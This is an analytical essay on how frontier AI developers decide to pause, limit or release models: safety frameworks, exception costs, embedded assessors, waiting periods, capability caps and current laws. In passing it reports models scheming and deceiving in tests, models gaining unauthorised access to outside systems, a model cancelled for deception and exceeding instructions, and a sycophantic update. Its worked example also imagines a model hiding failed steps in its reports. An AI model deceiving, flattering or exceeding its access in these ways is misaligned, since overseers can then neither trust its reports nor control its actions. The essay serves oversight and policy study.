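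Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar point about an earlier, temporary slowdown. He told Fortune (2026) that companies need to use the extra time for "serious preventative controls", and called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes a different view. In comments reported by Axios about OpenAI's August pause, she argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, not a fixed delay. Adler wants something closer to a rule, while Toner describes a standard that can adapt to each model, though outsiders will struggle to show that a company has taken too little time.

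### Going ahead on thin or late evidence

The most suspicious change to a criterion came on 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic released Opus 4, when the company amended a footnote about which attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. According to Anthropic, the earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them, so the company no longer had to protect its model weights against theft by a skilled employee.

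The old requirement may have been unrealistic, which would be a good reason to change it. But Anthropic changed it when a model was almost ready for release under it, which is when a company has most to gain from loosening a requirement. Anthropic followed its written criterion in adopting ASL-3, but it also used its power to edit that criterion to narrow what ASL-3 meant.

*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), by the journalist Garrison Lovely, describes another change. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4, its policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 text was outdated and that Anthropic had changed its approach in October 2024. That was seven months before the release, so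 the timing looks less convenient than the footnote's. Part of Lovely's complaint is that the company's main list of policy changes didn't mention the dropped promise, though a marked-up document linked from it did.

Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. According to a comment under the article, Anthropic didn't bring Apollo back to test the final version. Anthropic may have had good evidence of its own that the behaviour had improved, but a second outside test would have been more convincing.

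Other developers have had similar problems. Lovely cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's safety testing had shrunk from months to days. Google DeepMind released its flagship model weeks before it published a safety report, and the first version of that report had few details. Late publication prevents outsiders from checking the evidence while it could still affect the release, though it doesn't prove that the testing was late or poor.

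An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that spring made the model agree enthusiastically with almost anything users told it. An OpenAI employee boasted that it was the fastest update yet to the main version of the model. The company withdrew it days later, after users found the flaw, which OpenAI had either missed or underestimated. Relying on users to find flaws after release can work when a company can reverse the release and the early damage is limited, though there were reports of possible harm to people with mental illness in this case.

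Evidence can also arrive too late for a decision about testing. In two recent cases, OpenAI and Anthropic became more careful only after something had gone wrong. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause model training (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, because someone had accidentally given them internet access.

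In mid-August, while OpenAI was pausing some of its work, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Three months later, it announced that it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The August decision may still have been right, but Anthropic based it on an assessment of its progress that it soon had to revise.

### Comparing the cases

| Decision | Criterion written beforehand? | Main evidence | Cost of restraint | What followed |
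|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 for Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, with a default for uncertainty | Inconclusive biology tests | Filters and security work | Risk still unclear nine months later |
| Narrower insider requirement, May 2025 | Yes, but changed about a week before launch | Not clear | Anthropic avoided stricter security | Opus 4 released |
| Delay of gpt-oss, July 2025 | Not clear | Tests still to run | A later release | Released that year |
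| Limits on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No rule required them | Clear hacking ability | About two months of general sales | Safer version in June |
| Slowdown of GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Yes, but vague about when to resume | Strong hacking results | Delay and extra monitoring | Released after 27 days |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal bar, precision unknown | Deception and exceeding instructions | One release | Later model in November |
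| Mythos 5.2 below biology threshold, November 2026 | Yes, revised in May | Anthropic's assessment | None required by the finding | Too early to judge |
| Delay of pretraining, November 2026 | No rule known | None on the new model | At least six weeks | Estimated effect of two to three days |

Six of these eight decisions involved restraint. Written criteria clearly contributed to two of the six, the ASL-3 decision and the slowdown of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic seems to have limited Mythos Preview and delayed pretraining without any rule requiring it, and OpenAI's other two decisions are hard to classify. So developers sometimes hold back when no rule makes them, and their written policies have had some effect.

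In all six cases, the developer gave up fairly little, held back for a fairly short time, or had clear evidence of a problem. None involved a developer giving up its best model for a long time merely because it couldn't rule out a danger, which is the situation in which commercial interest should matter most. Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced in November, could become an exception if it lasts.

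The table can't show how often developers behave this way, because the public doesn't see a fair sample of their decisions. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. A company may leave no public record when it quietly drops a dangerous model, or when it rushes its tests without consequences. Companies also have reasons to publicise restraint, particularly when they are preparing to sell shares, as both OpenAI and Anthropic were in August, while journalists tend to look for broken promises. It isn't clear which distorts the record more.

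The companies also supplied most of the evidence about their own conduct. There are partial checks, such as the evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But outsiders mostly have to accept a developer's account of what it knew and why it acted.

It is even harder to tell what would have happened under a different kind of criterion. OpenAI's framework required it to slow Astra down, but earlier that week a member of its technical staff had already told a cybersecurity conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI might have held Astra back without the framework, though perhaps for less time.

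The decisions on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are the closest to a direct comparison, since both models raised concerns about hacking. Anthropic used judgment and kept its model from general release for about two months, while OpenAI followed a written rule and released its model after four weeks. OpenAI made its decision four months later, about a different model and with different safeguards, so Anthropic's longer delay is very weak evidence that judgment is more cautious than a rule.

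## Designs that fix part of the decision in advance

OpenAI's framework fixed in advance when the company had to slow down GPT-6 Astra, but left its leaders to judge when they could resume. A decision about a model has several parts, and a company or regulator can choose a rule or a standard for each. The *trigger* determines which models or events the policy covers. The *test* supplies the evidence, the *decider* interprets it, and the *default* applies if the evidence is inconclusive. The policy can also set how much *time* must pass and how someone may *depart* from the default.

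| Part | Why fix it early | Why leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Teams can plan safeguards, and nobody can exclude an awkward model later | Measures of capability go out of date |
| Test | Results stay comparable, and the developer can't pick a test it expects to pass | Models outgrow tests within months |
| Decider | A developer is a poor judge of its own release | An unforeseen problem may need other experts |
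| Default | Bias does most damage when the evidence is unclear | The cost of holding back varies between models |
| Time | Pressure to release is strongest once a model is finished | Some questions take longer to answer than others |
| Departure | An exception that costs nothing cancels the rule | Nobody can list every emergency |

The argument for waiting applies mostly to the trigger and the test, which depend on what future models can do. A company doesn't need to know anything about its next model to decide that the assessor will be someone without shares in the company. It can also choose a default from the stakes and a rough estimate of the risk. These choices should last longer than a particular test, and they apply to every release, whatever danger it poses. The argument for waiting therefore gives much less reason to postpone them, and they are also where a conflict of interest does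 the most harm.

### The price of an exception

A presumptive rule sets a default but allows departures for a good enough reason. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early proposal for what became safety frameworks, included such a rule. A developer would pause if its models' dangerous capabilities exceeded what its protections could handle. But it could continue if it believed that other developers' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using this exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

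METR included the clause because careful developers might otherwise stop while careless ones carried on. A developer using it would still have to test its models rigorously and keep working with governments on immediate limits on all developers, including itself. GovAI worried that an exception of this kind would tempt Anthropic to play down the risk from its models, so it is important that METR's clause requires a developer to declare its own models dangerous.

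The release example gives an idea of how much an exception should cost. A developer that bears a fifth of the harm gains 1 from a safe release and loses 4 from a dangerous one. If departing from a default of holding back costs it *k*, it will depart only if

(1 − *p*) − 4*p* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous. If the exception is free, the developer releases any model with a chance of danger below 20%. A cost of 0.5 lowers that limit to 10%, and a cost of 0.76 lowers it to 4.8%, which is the best limit for everyone affected. If the cost is 1 or more, the developer never departs, even with a model that is certainly safe. A more biased developer needs a higher price. One that bears only a tenth of the harm needs a price of 0.86.

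The economist Susanne Lohmann (1992) made a similar argument about central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*. In the model, governments do best with an independent central banker whom they can overrule only by accepting a penalty. The penalty protects the banker's independence in ordinary times, but in a crisis the banker gives way to avoid being overruled.

An exception restrains a developer only if using it carries a burden that the developer can't reduce itself. Lawrence Mulloy could waive the shuttle's launch constraint on his own authority, flight after flight, so the burden was close to zero. METR's clause relies on how staff and governments react to the admission, which the developer can influence but not control. The first such admission might lead to resignations and a government investigation. By the fifth, people might treat it as a formality, much as NASA's engineers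 got used to damaged O-rings. A requirement that doesn't depend on anyone being shocked, such as paying a fee or getting an outside body's consent, would probably remain a burden for longer.

Another weakness of the clause is that the developer decides whether it has exhausted the alternatives. An outside body could judge this too, and would need some knowledge of politics but none of the model.

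### Stopping boundaries in drug trials

The practice of deciding in advance how to respond to later evidence has a longer history in drug trials. Results accumulate over months or years, and it would be wrong to keep giving patients a placebo once a drug has clearly worked, or a drug that is clearly harming them. So researchers look at the results along the way. But each look adds another chance of a false finding. If a drug does nothing, a single analysis at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an effect. With five equally spaced looks, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is about 14%.

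The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (1979). Researchers divide the difference between the two groups by its standard error to get *z*. They stop at look *k* of five only if *z*, ignoring its sign, is at least 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

| Look | Share of the data available | *z* needed to stop | Equivalent significance level |
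|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.0226 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.0413 |

A clinical trial can analyze its results several times and keep the overall chance of a false finding at 5% by setting stricter requirements in advance for stopping at earlier analyses. Stopping at the first analysis requires a very large effect, because early results are based on few patients and often exaggerate it. By the last analysis, the requirement is almost the same as in a trial with only one.

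The researchers choose the outcome, the schedule of interim analyses and the stopping boundary before they have results. In many large trials, an independent data monitoring board then applies the boundary, and the sponsor normally doesn't see how the treatment groups compare. The board only makes recommendations, but a sponsor that ignores one will have to explain why to regulators.

Boards treat the boundary as a guideline. They may let a trial continue after it crosses the boundary for benefit, for instance if side effects remain unclear or follow-up has been short. The board for the CHARM trials of candesartan, a heart failure drug, did this after early results showed a striking reduction in deaths. By the end the reduction was much smaller and only borderline significant (*p* = 0.055). Boards also stop trials that haven't reached a boundary if harm appears, and they generally require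 less proof of harm than of benefit. Sometimes the decisive evidence comes from outside the trial. CARET, an American trial of beta carotene and vitamin A for preventing lung cancer, stopped 21 months early in 1996, after people taking the supplements developed more lung cancer than those on placebo. A Finnish trial had already reported similar harm from beta carotene, so the result was much harder to dismiss as chance.

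These overrides mostly concern evidence that a boundary for one outcome can't reflect. The people who make them also don't own the drug, so their reasons are more credible than a developer's reasons for ignoring its own threshold.

AI developers have the same problem with repeated looks. The original test in the release example wrongly clears 20% of dangerous models. Suppose after each failed test, a developer makes a small change that doesn't remove the danger, then tests again, releasing the model once it passes. If the results are independent, a dangerous model has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. To keep the total at 20% over five attempts, each attempt would have to clear no more than 4.4% of dangerous models. A developer should decide in advance how many attempts to allow, or make the test stricter with each one. It can set either rule without knowing what the next model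 will be like.

The rest of the analogy with clinical trials is weaker. A trial compares patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't, and measures an agreed outcome, such as death. Developers have no such comparison for catastrophic risk, so they can borrow the independent board and the limit on repeated looks at the data more easily than the numerical thresholds.

### Assessors inside the companies

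The closest equivalent to such a board in frontier AI is very new. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six members of METR's staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published a month earlier, set out a plan to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as the company's internal risk assessors. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of the company's research done by AI. OpenAI's four assessors started in November, each within an agreed scope.

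Both companies limit what the assessors can publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The delay may matter more, since a report published after a release can't influence it.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of how this works. Anthropic made heavy redactions, saying the evidence could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether the findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly how much is missing, but they can't check METR's interpretation of it.

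The developer still decides whether to release, since the assessors cannot stop it, but they can make it harder for the developer to report a convenient finding. A contingent rule that would be nearly useless at a company that assesses itself could therefore be quite effective at one with assessors inside.

There is a strong case for choosing the assessor early. A company that chooses after seeing the results can pick a sympathetic assessor, and if it negotiates publication terms then, it will know what it wants to hide. A company that invites assessors can presumably also decline to renew the arrangement, which gives them a reason not to be too difficult. Amodei would make embedded evaluators compulsory for all frontier companies, which would remove some of that leverage, particularly if someone other than the company chose the evaluators.

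Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases, internal use and training that pose an unacceptable risk to the public, under a well-defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secretive decisions. The procedure would be a rule, and "unacceptable risk" would be a standard. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still supports giving the government this power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

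### Waiting periods

A waiting period fixes little in advance besides its length. Amodei proposes that a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" should not help improve future frontier models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

The wait affects progress less than its length suggests, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research twice as fast. During a 14-day wait, the researchers do as much as they would have done in seven days with the new model, so they lose seven days. If the new model makes research only 10% faster, they lose just over one day. In general:

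time lost = length of the wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

The wait is most burdensome when a new model is a big improvement. This is useful because that is when people most need time to examine the model, and it happens without anyone having to measure the improvement.

The losses can also add up over successive models. Lifland reports estimates for a 60 to 90 day wait that starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which is a generous assumption. The median estimate is that this wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout this period instead, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland would like a longer wait, but they suggest that a recurring 14-day wait would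 delay dangerous capabilities more than the one-off pretraining delay would.

The trigger is the weak point of Amodei's version, because somebody has to decide what counts as "significantly greater". A developer could make ten improvements of 7% each, none of them significant on its own, and end up with a model almost twice as good. Comparing each model with the last model that went through a wait would prevent this.

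A waiting period is useful only if somebody uses it to learn something. Fourteen days is enough to repeat many of the tests developers already run, such as the two-day planning trial for Opus 4, but even 90 days is too short for a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices. The agency's power to extend the period helps because the agency can base an extension on what the first tests find.

Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the company announced the wait and the pretraining delay, according to Reuters, as cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). This is weak evidence against the fear that investors will punish any delay, since it covers only one morning's trading.

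### Limits on how capable a model may be

A capability limit restricts what developers can train, whereas a waiting period does not. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing such a limit on how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's measurements to help start a shared system.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one half, and a lower number means better predictions. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If the reported losses use natural logarithms, that is a perplexity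 of about 2, compared with about 2.5 for GPT-4o, which has a loss of about 0.90.

A developer would not cross a limit on general AI ability until it had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. The limit is attractive because it also covers dangers missing from a list of specific risks. Pachocki doesn't know what new abilities models will have and says that developers may not be testing for them.

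One practical difficulty is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, the average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.65. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that a naive comparison would put Anthropic much closer to a limit than OpenAI, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Several OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and it seems to be one of the smaller problems.

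Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises more serious objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes Pachocki's data and calls loss "an excellent research tool", but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan uses. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

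| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

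Kaplan also objects that developers could make a model's perplexity worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

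Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that companies could find better ways to train models while they stay below the limit, so progress could jump if they later lifted it.

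These are strong objections to a limit based on pretraining loss alone. But Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and listed advances outside pretraining among the plan's difficulties, so he and Kaplan disagree less than it might seem. Larsen and colleagues share most of Kaplan's worries but still think even the simple limit would be good, because it would slow development and companies could improve it over time. They compare it with other proposals for slowing AI, nearly all of which leave computing power, finished models or better algorithms unused, which a company could exploit later. Their first choice is to cap the computing power companies use for AI research.

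Kaplan would add three measurements: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer than loss to what people worry about, but the dispute over the speed of Anthropic's research showed that developers can't measure all of them as mechanically. A possible compromise is to use loss as a tripwire that brings in outside assessors to examine everything else. It would have to be one of several, since o3 would not have set it off.

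Pachocki doesn't say who would decide whether developers have reached the milestone that ends the limit. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it would be safe to resume. If he is right, reaching even a precise milestone might not show that the danger had passed.

### Principles that become rules

Another way to combine rules and standards is to start with one and move towards the other. Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024 that policymakers begin mostly with high-level principles for frontier AI, oversee closely how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. Requirements would probably become more specific over time, and a few could be specific from the start. The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and the paper warns that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if they are wrong.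 Two years later, they look like this:

| Assumption in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and changing fast | Still true |
| Many safety practices are new | Less true of misuse filters, still true of monitoring for misalignment |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | Mostly true, though outside evaluators now contribute |
| Developers' interests differ from the public's | True, with much more money at stake |
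| Regulators lack expertise and access | Partly true; the best access belongs to private assessors |
| Regulators are better at judging practices than at writing detailed rules | Probably true |
| Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty | True of the cost, less so of planning |

The assumptions that risks change fast and that safety practices are new favour principles, but a conflict of interest is a reason for rules. So is a weak regulator, because judging whether a company has met a vague principle takes more expertise than checking whether it has met a precise rule. Schuett and colleagues therefore call for close oversight and more regulatory capacity. Their recommendation is much weaker if governments adopt the principles without the oversight.

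At Anthropic, METR found it easier to judge the overall risk than to apply a precise threshold, which offers some support for the assumption about judging practices. But METR isn't a regulator, and few regulators have seen as much as it did.

Judging by the table, governments could now write rules for some dangers, such as help with making known weapons, where the threshold and the filters are fairly settled. Methods of monitoring for misalignment change too quickly for detailed rules. But if regulators wait for practices to settle, developers may put off expensive safeguards to keep them from becoming requirements. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting the date of the next review and committing to write the rule then, with or without an industry consensus.

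### What current laws fix

Three laws or official codes now cover frontier developers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary but offers one way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect in January 2027.

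| Part | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or a decision by the European Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Test | Four named risks; the developer chooses most tests | The developer chooses | The developer chooses |
| Decider | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; EU officials can intervene | The developer | The developer, with a new state office overseeing |
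| Default | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable under the developer's own criteria | None | None |
| Time | Safety report by release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Safety report by release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Departure | The developer can revise its framework but must justify changes | The developer must publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Much the same as SB 53 |

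All three specify the trigger and the deadlines precisely but let the developer judge how much risk is acceptable. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also set a default by banning the release of a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but later amendments removed the ban.

Choosing the trigger takes the most foresight, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations already looks doubtful. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that, and many with far fewer. If that figure includes everything the law counts, SB 53 did not cover some of the most capable models in the world in its first year. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate models below it. This rule, with a standard as a backstop,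 has held up better. California requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year, but the legislature has to act on them.

A less obvious strength of SB 53 is that it makes the voluntary promises in a large developer's published framework legally binding, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. However, the developer can change the framework. If SB 53 had been in force when Anthropic narrowed its insider requirement just before releasing Opus 4, the company could have published the change as much as three weeks after the release. A requirement to announce changes 30 days before they take effect would have been more useful. The maximum penalty is also tiny for a company of Anthropic's size, so it does little to deter exceptions.

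Lawsuits can raise that price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. Amodei also wants federal law to mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. But liability gives developers a reason to be careful about what they admit, which could make them reluctant to use an honest escape clause like METR's.

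### One release under a mixed design

Suppose a developer and a regulator agree on a policy before the next model exists. (The policy and the figures are invented.)

- Trigger: the policy covers any model that scores higher on a shared capability index than every model already assessed.
- Test: the developer runs the original test from the release example and may repeat it once. An outside assessor can add other tests.
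- Decider: the assessor estimates the chance that the model is dangerous. Either the assessor or the developer can stop the release.
- Default: the developer holds the model back unless that chance is below 4.8%.
- Time: nobody uses the model for AI research for 14 days, and the developer doesn't release it for 30.
- Departure: the developer's board can overrule the assessor, but must tell staff, the public and the regulator that it is releasing a model the assessor has not cleared. It must also pay a fee. Together these cost it 0.76.

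A new model finishes training and scores above all earlier ones, so the policy applies. By day 10 it has passed the test. New models have a 10% chance of being dangerous, and passing the test lowers that to 2.7%. A simple contingent rule would now allow the release.

On day 14, engineers start using the model for research. On day 20, one of them notices that it has been hiding failed steps in its reports. None of the tests covers this. The assessor looks at the records and judges that such behaviour is five times as likely in a dangerous model as in a safe one. The odds that the model is dangerous rise to 10 to 72, or a 12% chance. Releasing it would now lose 1.56 on average, so the assessor stops the release.

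The developer bears only a fifth of the harm. It would still release the model if the decision were its own, since 12% is below its limit of 20%, and it expects to gain 0.39 from the release. But it would lose 0.76 by overruling the assessor, so it accepts the delay.

The assessor then designs a test for this behaviour that flags 90% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. If the test flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 56%, and even the developer no longer wants to release it. If the test clears the model, the chance falls to 1.5%. If that happens on day 45, the developer releases the model 15 days later than the policy's minimum, for an average gain of 0.68.

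The factor of five was a guess, and the developer may object to it, but the assessor didn't need an exact figure. Any factor above 1.8 would have raised the chance of danger above 4.8% and justified the extra test.
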